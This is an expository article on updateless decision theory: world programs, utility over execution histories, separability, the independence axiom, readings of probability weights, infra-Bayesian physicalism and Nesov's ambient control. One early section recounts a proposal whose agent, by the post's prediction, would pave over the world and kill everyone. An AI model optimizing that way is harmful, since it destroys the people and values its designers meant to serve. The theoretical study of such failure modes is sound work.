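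U must also determine what a second copy of a person is worth. Matolcsi replaces Beauty's money with chocolate. At each waking she chooses between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece if a fresh random number between 0 and 1 is below p. If two pieces are worth twice as much as one, even though she forgets eating them, the bet on heads is worth 0.5 and the bet on the random number is worth 0.5p + 0.5 × 2p = 1.5p, so she is indifferent at p = 1/3. But she might think that repeating an identical, forgotten experience adds nothing. The second bet is then worth 0.5p + 0.5 × (1 − (1 − p)²), and she is indifferent at about p = 0.382. The coin and the calls to S are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes only from how U values the repetition.

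### Making chosen strings more probable

*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (LessWrong, 23 December 2011) proposes a way to avoid searching for objects in histories. The designer picks a string of bits that describes the shape of a paperclip and tells the agent to maximize the probability of that string under the universal prior. The agent's choices can affect this probability because the prior depends on the outputs of all programs, including some that contain the agent.

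Suppose a program for our universe takes L bits, and a further instruction of k bits reads out part of that universe and prints the result. If the result is the paperclip string, the combined program adds 2^−(L+k) to the string's probability. The agent can raise this probability by arranging the world so that more instructions, and shorter ones, print the string. The post therefore predicts that the agent would pave over the world until it looked like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible. The agent would be willing to kill everyone, as would AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its observations by giving shorter programs more weight. But it probably would not destroy itself by mining its own processor for silicon, as AIXI would.

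A designer can also tell the agent to balance two outcomes, for example by minimizing |P(A) − P(B)|, where A is a paperclip string and B is a staple string. If P(A) is 0.003 and P(B) is 0.001, more staples in any universe improve the score and more paperclips make it worse. If the numbers were reversed, more paperclips would improve the score. The value of a paperclip in one world depends on what the other worlds contain, so this utility function is not separable.

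The post ends by warning that well-meaning people might work out which descriptions of a human brain correspond to happiness and ask an agent to make those more probable, and that many other human values would be lost. A commenter doubted that the method avoids the translation problem, because the physical description of a memory chip looks nothing like the string stored on it. Another replied that a fairly short program converts one into the other. The first commenter suggested trying this on a computer built inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The commenter thought that in many cases the instructions for finding and reading the memory would be longer than the universe and the wanted content together. If so, k would be very large, and the agent would have little influence on the string through real paperclips.

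Six days later, another LessWrong user replied with a version in which the agent controls the digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts. The digits encode which programs halt, and the agent is one of those programs. A halting oracle can be built from the constant, the next oracle up depends on the first, and so on, so the agent appeared to control the entire arithmetical hierarchy. The user found this alarming, because a weaker agent should not be able to control a higher oracle. The answer in the discussion was that this is normal for such agents. When a deterministic agent S returns Y, "S returns Y" is a mathematical fact, and so is everything that follows from it. The agent can use such a dependence only to the extent that it can predict how the other fact varies with its output, which it cannot do for most facts that high in the hierarchy.

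### Which computations a physical world runs

Dai's agent needs a criterion for when a physical process runs a given program before it can locate itself in P, because an actual universe has no line of code labeled "call S". Kosoy and Appel (2021) provide a formal criterion in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

This approach starts from the faults of agents like AIXI, which treat themselves as separate from their environment. Such an agent needs "bridge rules" that connect the laws of physics to its camera and motors, and these rules may take more bits to state than the laws do. Bridge rules also make some odd hypotheses short to state. "All the pixels are black" is easy to express in terms of observations, so a theory in which physics changes whenever the camera goes dark is only slightly longer than the ordinary theory. The agent would therefore be seriously unsure what happens if someone throws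 a towel over the camera. The same exception would be very long if it were stated in terms of particles, so it would get almost no weight.

In Kosoy and Appel's framework, a hypothesis jointly describes the physical state of the world and the outputs of a finite set of programs. They call a complete assignment of outputs to those programs a computational universe. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions (strictly, measures with a total of at most 1), so the agent can leave a program's output open without assigning probabilities to the possibilities. The bridge transform adds a third item, the set of computational universes that the physical facts do not distinguish. If program R returns 1 in every member of that set, the physical world determines R's output, and R counts as running.

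The transform admits a distribution over all three items only if it meets the following condition. However we replace the computational universes with others, if we keep only the cases where the replacement is still in the undistinguished set, what remains must be compatible with the original hypothesis. In other words, we can change the mathematics freely as long as the physical evidence about it stays the same.

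Suppose R returns 0 or 1, the agent has no probability for either, and a lamp responds to R as follows:

| | Lamp is red | Lamp is green |
|---|---|---|
| If R returns 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If R returns 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Common to both | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two distributions share 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 of their probability, and that part could occur without anything computing R. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that R is not running is at most this overlap, so here R is running with probability at least 0.6. R might not be running at all if the lamp behaved identically in both cases, and would certainly be running if the lamp were always red for 0 and always green for 1.

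Preferences in this framework are about computations, so they don't have to refer to fields or particles. An agent that wants diamonds cares about whether the world runs the physics that defines diamonds. An agent that wants gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, cares about the program that calculates the cells. It counts gliders in any region where the physical world determines the cells, provided the region includes all the earlier cells they depend on. The same utility function therefore works under any theory of physics. This also seems to imply that an exact enough simulation of a diamond is as good as a diamond.

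The agent locates itself in the same way, by determining which inputs the world runs its source code on. Dai's agent takes responsibility for every call to S with X, including calls in which someone has supplied false memories. Kosoy and Appel object that no agent can learn under that rule, because learning requires trusting one's memory. In their version, the agent is responsible for its action after a given history only if the world really ran its code at each earlier step.

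Under this framework, running more computations can never make an outcome worse, a consequence that the framework's inventors find odd. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. They require it because the bridge transform can establish that a computation is running but never that it is not, since a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on further computations. Death must then be the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and an additional copy can never be bad because the best-off copy determines the score. The worst outcome for an unselfish agent must be the destruction of everything that matters, even though people can imagine worlds so full of suffering that they would prefer an empty one.

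Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, starting with the one they find most plausible. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, in which case their preferences need a different theory, perhaps one that predicts which of several copies a person will experience being. The formalism may be wrong, though the simplest fix breaks the rule that a more detailed description of the world should yield more detailed conclusions. An agent that has never died may give some probability to an afterlife and so rank death above the worst case. The last response is to accept the principle. Kosoy reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later and called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. She wrote that every solution she knew required accepting some strange philosophical claim, but that the framework was still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world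 that contains that agent.

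## Setting the utility function over execution histories

Once the designer has listed the world programs, U must assign a number to every vector of their histories. Defining U over histories lets it give different numbers to two very different runs that return the same values, which a simpler design based only on return values could not do.

Suppose one program prints 0 immediately, and another simulates a village for a thousand years, deletes the result and then prints 0. Anyone who cares about the villagers has to distinguish the two runs by their execution histories, because the printed values are the same. Many programs that describe worlds also have no final value. A program for a universe that goes on forever never returns anything, but its infinite history contains everything that happens.

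Setting a utility function over histories is difficult because programs that compute the same function can have different histories. One program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5,050, but the first has 99 additions in its history and the second has one multiplication and one division. This difference hardly matters for a sum, but it does for the village. One program might calculate every day in turn, while another reaches the last day by a shortcut that skips day 200. The designer then has to decide whether the villagers' day 200 happens in the second program.

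Attaching preferences to the function instead would remove this problem, but preferences could then no longer depend on the villagers in the first example, since both of those programs compute the same constant. The choice of code would still matter, because an agent with limited time may be able to prove something about one program that it cannot prove about an equivalent one, so the code affects the probabilities in M. If the list includes both versions of a universe, the designer must also avoid accidentally counting that universe twice.

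### Utility as a weighted sum

The simplest kind of utility function is separable:

U(E1, E2, ...) = w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + ...

Here u1 depends only on the history of P1, and w1 is the world weight of P1. Dai uses this form when the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another. Ordinary expected utility is the same formula, where each program is a possible state of the world, its weight is the probability of that state, and u is the utility of what happens there. Dai's treatment of counterfactual mugging is an example.

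A separable function is much easier to write down. For twenty programs with two histories each, the designer supplies 40 utilities and 20 weights, whereas a general U needs more than a million numbers, one for each vector of histories. The agent also needs fewer probabilities from M, only those for each program's histories and not for their combinations, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

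With infinitely many programs, this becomes a difference in principle, because McAllister's sum over vectors can fail. The probabilities in that sum must add up to 1. Suppose each program has two histories and, under M, they all behave like independent fair coins. Every infinite vector then has probability zero, so the probabilities can't add up to 1. A general U would need an integral in place of the sum, while a separable U needs only the two probabilities for each program.

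### A preference that no weighted sum can express

An agent wants mathematicians to prove a certain theorem in at least one of two worlds. It doesn't care which world, and a second proof adds no utility. In the table, 1 stands for a history with a proof and 0 for a history without one.

| P1 | P2 | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any separable U for two programs must satisfy this equation:

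U(1,1) + U(0,0) = U(1,0) + U(0,1)

Both sides equal w1 × [u1(1) + u1(0)] + w2 × [u2(1) + u2(0)]. In the table, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so no weights and utilities can produce these numbers. Different numbers with the same ranking would fail too. If a separable U gives (1,0) and (1,1) the same value, P2's history makes no difference. If it also gives (0,1) and (1,1) the same value, P1's history makes no difference either, so (0,0) must have the same value as the other three.

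This affects the agent's choice. Suppose output a leads to (1,0) or (0,1) with equal probability, while output b leads to (1,1) or (0,0) with equal probability. Each world has a 50% chance of a proof under either output, so every separable U scores the two outputs equally. The agent in the table scores a at 1 and b at 0.5.

A choice among three boxes raises the same issue. The first box holds an apple in both worlds, the second holds an orange in both, and the third holds an apple in P1 and an orange in P2. If each fruit has the same utility in either world, the third box's expected utility can't exceed that of the better of the other two, whatever the probabilities. An agent with a joint preference for variety across worlds can still choose the third box. Dai concluded that such an agent cannot be said to have a belief about whether the real world is P1 or P2. In *Why the beliefs/values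 dichotomy?* (2009), he asked why human preferences divide into beliefs and values. He thought the question was important because people tend to regard beliefs as more objective than values.

### How general the general form is

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai claims that a utility function on vectors can always represent the agent's preferences. These include joint preferences like the one about the theorem. The agent may also care whether people thrive in a world it is not in, and U can represent this because a program can be on the list without ever calling S. U can also represent preferences about pure mathematics. For example, a program might search for an odd perfect number, an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, and U might be higher if the search succeeds.

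In a later comment, Dai said that an ordering of the histories of all possible computations seemed general enough for any conceivable preference except preferences about uncomputable universes. A numerical U also requires that the agent can rank any two vectors and that the ranking does not go in circles. Even then, U may not exist. Suppose the amount of good in each of two worlds, P1 and P2, can be any real number. An agent always prefers more good in P1, however much P2 loses, and considers P2 only to break ties. No real-valued function can represent this ranking, which is called lexicographic. The problem does not arise if the number of vectors is finite.

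The agent also needs numerical utilities, because it can't calculate an average from a ranking alone. The utilities 0, 1 and 2 rank a bad, a fair and a good history in the same order as 0, 1 and 10, but they can lead to different choices. For example, the agent might choose between a safe output that guarantees the fair history and a gamble with a 30% chance of the good history and a 70% chance of the bad one. The safe output scores 1 with either set of numbers, while the gamble scores 0.6 with the first set and 3 with the second. By choosing the numbers, the designer decides how willing the agent is to gamble on mathematical facts it has not worked out.

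Programs that never halt are also hard to evaluate. A designer can set u to 1 if a program ever prints a proof and to 0 otherwise. After a billion steps without a proof, u could still be 0 or 1, so the agent has to rely on M's probability that a proof will appear. If u instead adds up all the good in an infinite history, the total may be infinite. Halving the value of each successive day prevents this, but if the first day is worth 1, everything after the twentieth day is worth only about two millionths.

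With infinitely many programs, the total of their weighted utilities can depend on the order in which they are numbered, even if every history has a finite utility. Suppose the weighted utilities are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they approach about 0.693. If we take two positive terms before each negative one, the same terms approach about 1.040. Bounding utility removes this problem. If every program's utility is between −B and B, and the weights sum to 1, the total always exists, lies between −B and B, and doesn't depend on the order. The drawback is that beyond some point, additional good in a world must count for less and less.

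### Preferences about oneself

Because X is not an argument of U, U can refer to the person in the red room, but not to "me". Suppose a program makes two copies of someone, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Each can keep $10 or give the other $20. If each copy cares only about itself, both keep the money and end with $10. But any U that increases with each copy's money is higher when both give, and so end with $20 each, than when both keep. The designer could make U depend only on the red copy's money, but then the blue copy would also act to increase the red copy's money.

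Before the copying, a selfish person would agree to have both copies send. Someone who has woken in the red room and cares only about the person there has no reason to send, because the blue copy's decision is already outside their control. A defender of Dai's approach can argue that the original plan should stand, as in counterfactual mugging. An egoist can reply that the theory has replaced a selfish preference with a different one.

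Shortly before he proposed the theory, Dai considered preferences about copies in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when one is. In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and both of you wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get an effective vaccine, so you press C.

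Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to work. Pressing A succeeds half the time, and pressing C always succeeds. But each person's chance of getting the effective vaccine is 50% whichever button you both press, so adding up the two people's prospects gives no reason to choose C. According to Dai, this is because "immunizes me with vaccine A" has no utility by itself, since its value depends on what the other person receives. If we describe the consequences for both people together, they are the same whether you are the original or the copy, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision.

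World programs handle this case without a joint preference across worlds. Vaccine A works in P1, vaccine B works in P2, and pressing C leads to success in both. Each u evaluates the history of a whole world, including both people, so the weighted sum gives the right answer. The agent's preferences are separable between the two worlds, though not between the two people.

### The independence axiom

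Dai used the vaccine example to challenge the independence axiom of standard decision theory. The axiom requires an agent that prefers A to B also to prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any C. Dai explains the justification for the axiom as being that only one world is actual, so what happens in other possible worlds should not affect what one prefers in this one. This justification doesn't apply to two locations in the same world, because both are actual.

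In the comments, Nesov extended the objection to every kind of uncertainty, arguing that possible worlds can trade with each other. Suppose a coin toss determines whether agent A or agent B comes into existence. Each could produce 10 units of what it values or 30 units of what the other values. Each has an expected utility of 5 if both would produce what they themselves value, and 15 if both would produce what the other values. Another commenter replied that if possible worlds interact, whoever modeled them did so incorrectly.

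Nesov's agents can have separable utility functions, however. Agent A can add up half of what it values in each world. If A has a reason to help, it is that B's decision depends on A's, and that dependence belongs in M. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure. So what happens in one world can matter to a choice in another either because the outputs are logically connected or because the agent has a joint preference. Only a joint preference makes U non-separable. An agent whose worlds are connected only through M may seem to violate independence when we look at one act, but it can still satisfy the axiom when it ranks whole policies.

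The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence. Dai's agent gives up consequentialism, so Hammond's result does not require it to satisfy the axiom. The common money-pump argument against violating independence works only if the agent reconsiders its plan after a coin toss. In that argument, a trader charges the agent to change its plan before the toss, then charges it again to change back afterwards. An agent that keeps to its plan declines the second trade.

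Dai's rule still relies on independence in one place. It averages U with the probabilities from M, which means that U can be as irregular as the designer likes across worlds, but the agent must treat mathematical uncertainty in the standard way. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in 1953 that makes the difference visible:

| | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Chance of nothing |
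|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| First choice, risky | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Second choice, safer | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Second choice, riskier | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. If u is the utility of the money alone, the first preference requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second requires the opposite.

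If the prize depends on which of a hundred tickets someone draws, the designer can use a hundred world programs, one for each ticket. The four options are then four different vectors, and a non-separable U can rank them as most people do. If the prize depends instead on two digits of π that the agent has not computed, the probabilities are in M and the contradiction returns. It is unclear why the source of the uncertainty should matter so much. In March 2026 Dai wrote that his theory came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. Expected utility was his placeholder for a problem that, he wrote, was still open as far as he knew.

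### Only the product of weight and utility matters

In a separable U, the weight of a world never appears without the utility it multiplies. Suppose one output produces a gain in P1 and another produces a gain in P2. Three designers describe the agent's preferences as follows:

| | Weight of P1 | Gain in P1 | Product | Weight of P2 | Gain in P2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First designer | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 |
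| Second designer | 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 0.5 | 24 | 12 |
| Third designer | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 0.8 | 15 | 12 |

If all three agents rescale every other utility in each world by the same factor, they make the same choices in every situation, so nobody could tell from their behavior whether they consider P1 likely. Ordinary decision theory avoids this ambiguity by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every world. We can then infer an agent's weights from its bets.

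But the assumption can be wrong, and Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* gives hyperinflation as an example. Suppose an agent gives hyperinflation a weight of 0.2, and hyperinflation would reduce a dollar to a hundredth of its present value. The agent prefers a bet that pays $1 if there is no hyperinflation to one that pays $10 if there is, because the first is worth 0.8 to it and the second 0.02. An observer who valued a dollar equally in both worlds would infer that the agent's probability of hyperinflation was below 1/11.

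Matolcsi suggests betting with stakes that events on Earth do not affect, such as the appearance of a happy planet far away, but finds that even this fails for some questions. If the bet is on whether we live in a simulation, the planet could appear inside the simulation or outside it. If the bet is on the number of alien civilizations, an extra planet may be worth less in a universe already full of life.

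M's probabilities cannot be set this freely. They are tied to particular outputs, and a mathematical intuition that makes wrong predictions about a program is mistaken. For this reason, Dai described his agent as having beliefs about mathematical facts but not necessarily about empirical ones.

### Four readings of the weights

Choices do not determine what the weights mean, so an interpretation has to come from elsewhere. Dai discusses four interpretations in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), each of which he had held or considered at some time.

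| Reading | Dai's difficulty |
|---|---|
| One world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is | Which world is real seems arbitrary, and most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky |
| All worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in | Before I observe anything, no world seems likelier than another, but the weights cannot all be equal |
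| Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real they are | The degrees of reality seem arbitrary, and we know nothing about what determines them |
| All worlds are real, and the weights are how much I care about each one | How much I care also seems arbitrary, but perhaps I am allowed to have arbitrary values |

Dai leans toward the last reading. The original weights are supposed to represent total ignorance, yet he sees no way to write them down without putting some information in. Weights based on program length contain information about which universal machine the designer used. Dai argues that appealing to useful information evolution has put in people's genes only moves the problem, because if evolution works like Bayesian updating, it must have had a prior too. Arbitrary weights are easier to accept as values than as beliefs. The reading also suits an updateless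 agent because its weights never change in response to evidence, which would be peculiar for beliefs but not for values.

A person can care more about a world without wanting to be in it. Suppose someone cares nine times as much about futures where a coin lands heads as about futures where it lands tails. They would rather get a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, but they may be indifferent to how it lands.

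Opinions can still be wrong under this reading. Someone who cares mostly about simple worlds and says that a coin is fair may have overlooked evidence that it is biased. They are then mistaken about what follows from their own weights. But if two people disagree about the weights themselves, the reading leaves no fact for either to be wrong about. This will trouble anyone who thinks that a confident belief in Bigfoot next door is an error rather than a matter of taste.

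### The wishful-thinking objection

One of Dai's commenters asked why, if the weights are a matter of preference, a person shouldn't choose weights that favor worlds where everything turns out well. Simple worlds allow terrible things to happen, and a world where wishes come true would be more pleasant. He added that he wins easily in infinitely many worlds, and that in others his success depends on how much of his skin he covers in red paint. He saw no reason to give special attention to the simple ones.

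Dai answered that people do not have such preferences. They care about worlds where things go badly and want to make those worlds better. He compared changing the weights to comfort oneself to changing one's utility function so that everything has infinite utility. The agent would then be satisfied by its new standards but would have done nothing for the things it cared about before.

Dai also proposed a test in which someone proves that all possible worlds are real and that your decisions depend on which ones you care about. If you would not then put all your money into lottery tickets, he suggested, you already care more about simple worlds. With a weight of one in ten million on winning, a $1 ticket for a $1 million prize returns 10 cents on average. You would want the ticket only if you gave the winning worlds more than ten times that weight.

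The commenter agreed that this was a good point but still thought there was a fact about what he would experience, because he had tried wishing for things and failed to get them. That memory counts against worlds where wishes have always worked, but it does not exclude worlds where they start working tomorrow. He could dismiss those only if he already favored simple laws. Dai's replies therefore explain why someone with ordinary preferences has no reason to adopt wishful weights, but under his reading nothing could show that an agent that started with wishful weights would be making a mistake.

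### The agent as a follower of a fixed rule

All four readings treat the agent as caring about what happens in various worlds. McAllister proposed a different way to understand an agent with a separable utility function. Such an agent may pay Omega $100 without taking comfort in the $10,100 on tails. It may care only about the actual world, and only about whether its act maximizes a fixed function that its builder installed. The weights in that function are then part of the agent's standard of right action rather than an expression of its beliefs.

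He called such an agent the ultimate deontologist, meaning someone who judges acts by rules rather than by their results. The builder chose the rule for its expected results, but the agent follows it because following it is right. Omega therefore cannot really make this agent worse off. The agent loses $100, but by paying it gets everything it wants. If Omega asked for utility instead of money, the agent could not comply, because whatever it did would turn out to maximize its utility.

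Several readers objected that any agent fits this description. A program that always takes the first option on a list could be equally satisfied with having done so. McAllister offered his proposal as a way to make sense of the agent's behavior, and compared it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practice of explaining a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. The proposal fails to explain what distinguishes Dai's agent from others, for the reason his readers gave, but it does make it easier to see how an agent could pay after the toss without believing that the other outcome is still possible. The builder still has to choose the weights without guidance from the rule.

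### What the general form rules out

A similar objection applies to U itself. If the histories record what S returns, a designer can choose any table that pairs inputs with outputs, then set U to 1 when S follows the table and to 0 when it does not. An agent with this utility function will follow the table, even if that means refusing Omega or burning its money. No behavior could then show that an agent lacks a utility function over histories.

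The same method can accommodate Allais's choices, even when digits of π settle the gambles. A history records which option the agent took, so U can assign lower utility to winning nothing after refusing a sure million than to winning nothing after taking a long shot. Critics of expected utility object that if outcomes can include any such detail, the independence axiom doesn't rule out any pattern of choices.

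The objection is serious if someone uses the form to predict an unknown agent's behavior. It matters less for Dai's purpose, which is to determine what S should return once U and M are given. Under Dai's assumptions about counterfactual mugging, for example, refusing to pay a reliable predictor is a mistake. The theory's practical content therefore depends on how the designer restricts U, such as by counting only money. Dai said that his very general ordering appeared rather useless for deciding how to merge different agents' preferences.

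The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern took a different approach in 2006. In their theory, a person chooses between programs, such as "if the forecast is rain, take the umbrella, otherwise leave it", and ranks them without first listing the possible states of the world or the possible outcomes. Blume, Easley and Halpern prove that if the ranking satisfies certain axioms, there is a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability distribution and a utility function that reproduce it. Each program then corresponds to a function from states to outcomes, and the person prefers one program to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

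Dai derives the choice from the world programs and the utility function, whereas Blume, Easley and Halpern derive the states, probabilities and utilities from a person's choices. Their states are therefore part of the person's point of view, as the probabilities and utilities are. Their theory also excludes some rankings of programs, because the theorem covers only those that satisfy its axioms. Before the agent is written, Dai's designer has no ranking of programs to start from and must decide directly which histories are better.

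## How an output affects programs without a causal link

Given the world programs and U, S still has to determine which histories go with each output. These include the histories of programs that never call S, even programs on machines that no signal from the agent will ever reach. What such a program does can still depend partly on what S returns, because the program can be mathematically related to S's code.

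### From a direct call to a proof

Suppose S must return two bits on input X. A program P1 calls S with X and uses both bits. The rest of P1's run is a computational consequence of the output, and S can trace it step by step.

In the first example of a logical consequence in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, P2 calls a different program, S', which returns the same output as S for every input. S' need not share any code with S. If S returns 10, so does S', and P2 runs as if it had called S. If S' returns the same output as S for only some inputs, S still affects P2 when X is one of those inputs.

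In another of Dai's examples, P3 calls a program that returns only the first bit of S's output. P3 runs the same way whether S returns 10 or 11, but it can still change which output is best. Suppose P1's history is worth 10 if S returns 01, 8 if S returns 11, and nothing otherwise, while P3's history is worth 6 if the first bit is 1 and nothing otherwise. For P1 alone, 01 is the best output. When S adds the two values, 11 becomes the best output, with a score of 14 against 10 for 01.

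P4 contains a disguised copy of S. A compiler may have translated the copy into another language and mixed its instructions with those of other routines, so neither the name nor the text of S appears in P4. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program computes the same function as S.

One of Dai's readers suggested a formal model that avoids the search, in which the world program contains calls to an "oracle" that always returns what S will later return. S replaces the oracle calls with each possible output in turn, runs the world program, and picks the output with the best result. The calls mark every place where the output has an effect, and the reader pointed out that S could not otherwise find all those places, because of Rice's theorem. The reply was that an AI has to judge what other programs do anyway, with fallible methods, and so needs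 a way to handle mathematical uncertainty. An AI that met Omega in real life would find no marked calls, and a person who marked them in advance might be solving most of the problem for it.

In Dai's specification, M estimates how S's output affects other programs. If M assigns a probability of 0.8 that a routine in P4 is a copy of S, and 0.2 that it is unrelated to S, any difference the output would make to P4 counts for 80% of its full value.

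P5 proves facts about S without running it. For example, it might prove that the first bit of S's output is 1 and open a gate on that basis. If P5 proves only true statements, it can find this proof only if S does return 10 or 11. P5 contains no copy of S, not even a disguised one, so a search for copies would miss P5. Yudkowsky thought of Omega as a predictor of this kind, which reasons about the agent's program without fully simulating it. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he admitted that his theory did not yet have a way to represent such computations. P5 may also stop searching for a proof after a fixed time. Two versions of S with the same output can then affect P5 differently, if facts about one of them take longer to prove.

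### Controlling a program that has only one result

A control problem usually comes with a formula that gives the outcome in terms of variables one can set, such as a room's temperature in terms of the heater's dial. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov explains how Dai's agent can do without one. He starts from a model of Newcomb's problem by Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor. Lightly reworded, with S as the agent, 1 for taking the opaque box and 2 for taking both, it is:

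```
program World1():
    opaque = 0 if S() returns 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    extra = 1,000 if S() returns 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The call in the first line is the prediction, and the call in the second is the choice. S takes no input here. The two calls are not variables, because replacing each with the full code of S would give a longer program with nothing to adjust. World1 is a constant program, meaning its code alone determines its result, just as the expression 3 + 4 has the result 7.

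The result of World1 is 1,000,000 if S returns 1, and 1,000 if S returns 2. World1 contains the code of S, which is the agent's procedure for choosing, so the agent's choice determines the result even though World1 never had more than one result.

A reader of Nesov's post saw no need for anything elaborate. The agent could list its possible actions, put each one in place of the call to the agent, run the world program, and return the action with the highest payoff. This method works for World1. The answer the reader got was to look at Nesov's next program, in which the predictor runs a program Q that computes the same output as S but doesn't otherwise resemble it:

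```
program World2():
    opaque = 0 if Q() returns 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    extra = 1,000 if S() returns 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

Suppose the agent substitutes its actions only at the call that names S. If Q returns 1, action 1 yields 1,000,000 and action 2 yields 1,001,000. If Q returns 2, they yield 0 and 1,000. Action 2 yields 1,000 more in both cases, so the agent takes both boxes without needing to run Q. But Q computes the same output as S, so Q also returns 2 and the agent gets 1,000. An agent that knows the outputs match compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes only the opaque box. Substituting only at the call that names S amounts to causal decision theory, because it varies the act and holds the prediction fixed.

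Nesov remarks that he could have renamed the agent at the second call too. With no named call left, the substitution method would show no effect, and both actions would get the same score.

Nesov also gives a version of the problem that appears to include the missing formula for how the outcome depends on the decision. World3(action) receives the agent's choice as its only parameter, but it still calls Q for the prediction. Someone who reads this program as a description of what the agent controls will vary the parameter and forget about Q. Nesov instead substitutes S() for the parameter, which turns World3 back into World2, and then works out every dependence from scratch. He thinks that the agent should use the definitions of itself and the world to discover how the outcome depends on the decision, and that a ready-made formula in the problem statement can mislead it.

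He calls this ambient control because the agent acts wherever something follows from statements about its decision, rather than from any one location. "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere", he writes, and part of its work is to find out where its decision matters. Nesov came to regard Dai's theory as a slightly less formal version of ambient control, in which M finds those places.

### From programs to definitions

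This account also works when the world isn't a program, and Nesov soon extended it to anything that axioms can define. Let A be the value that S returns, and let V be the utility of what actually happens, which is a single fixed value. A programmer could define V as the result of World2, but a set of axioms would also work, because the agent only needs to prove statements about V, not calculate it.

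For example, let V be 0 if A is the square of a whole number, and 1 otherwise. If A is 2, checking the whole numbers one at a time would go on forever without establishing that V is 1. A short proof can establish it, because 1 × 1 is less than 2 and 2 × 2 is more. An agent that can find such proofs knows that returning 2 gives V = 1 and returning 4 gives V = 0.

Nesov calls the definition of V the agent's preference. The definition matters as well as the value it picks out. If S returns 1, then "the result of World2" and "one million" define the same number, but an agent with the second definition would have no reason to prefer either action, because the number is one million whatever S returns. Nesov argues that everything is open to ambient control in principle, since anything can be defined axiomatically. In practice, the agent's choices make no difference to many definitions, such as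 "one million" or "the largest prime below 100".

Dai's designer has to give U a value even for vectors that never occur, whereas Nesov's designer defines only the actual utility. The agent then derives a function F that gives a utility for each possible action, whereas textbook decision problems provide this payoff table at the start. For World2, the agent finds F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. Nesov requires that the agent can prove both that F(A) equals V and that F has a definite utility for each action. Without the second requirement, a function that equals V for every action would qualify, but it would not help the agent choose.

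The world does not have to be deterministic either. Suppose an atom's chance of decaying depends on which of two machines S switches on. The laws of physics may not determine whether the atom will decay, but the chance is a definite number, and the designer can define V in terms of it. According to Nesov, ambient control needs determinism only in the step from a definition to what it defines.

### Settling a fact without changing it

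If World2 returns 1,000,000, that is a mathematical fact that was true before anyone built the agent. Nobody can change it, so it may seem pointless for the agent to deliberate about it.

The agent does not change what World2 returns, which was never 1,000 at one time and 1,000,000 later. But the agent's deliberation is part of the reason World2 returns what it does. Similarly, if a program sorts a list of names and prints the first one, it is a mathematical fact that it prints "Adams", but the program's comparisons of the names still determine that result. In the same way, S returns 1 because it compares 1,000,000 with 1,000.

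Removing the comparison may change the result. Suppose the programmer believes that deliberation is pointless and replaces S with a program that returns 2 immediately. A predictor that matches the new program will also return 2. The new world program is constant, like the old one, but it returns 1,000.

Nesov's own answer concerns what the agent knows. World2's code fixes its result, but it doesn't follow that the agent can work the result out. The agent can prove some facts and not others, and statements about its own decision, such as "S returns 1", have an unusual property. The agent usually cannot infer whether such a statement is true before it decides, but it can make the statement true or false by deciding. It can therefore ask what else would follow in each case:

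- if S returns 1, World2 returns 1,000,000;
- if S returns 2, World2 returns 1,000.

Nesov calls this pair a moral argument for returning 1, because an agent that has proved it is justified in acting on it. When the agent acts, the first "if" becomes true and World2's result follows. (The second "if" is then false, which makes it hard to say what the second statement means and belongs to the problem of computing what follows from an output.)

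### Physical causation as a special case

Dai treats the physical universe as a world program, so the ordinary effects of an action, which a causal theorist would also count, are computational consequences. Suppose P calculates each moment of a universe from the moment before, and at one step it runs S in a robot beside a lamp. If S returns "press", the lamp is on at the next step and moths gather around it a minute later.

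Suppose a second robot, on a distant planet, has its own lamp and runs a program equivalent to S. No signal passes between the planets. An agent using causal decision theory holds the distant lamp's state fixed when it compares outputs, whereas Dai's agent treats both lamps as on if S returns "press" and both as off if it doesn't. In this example, Dai's agent counts every physical effect of the output and also some of its logical consequences.

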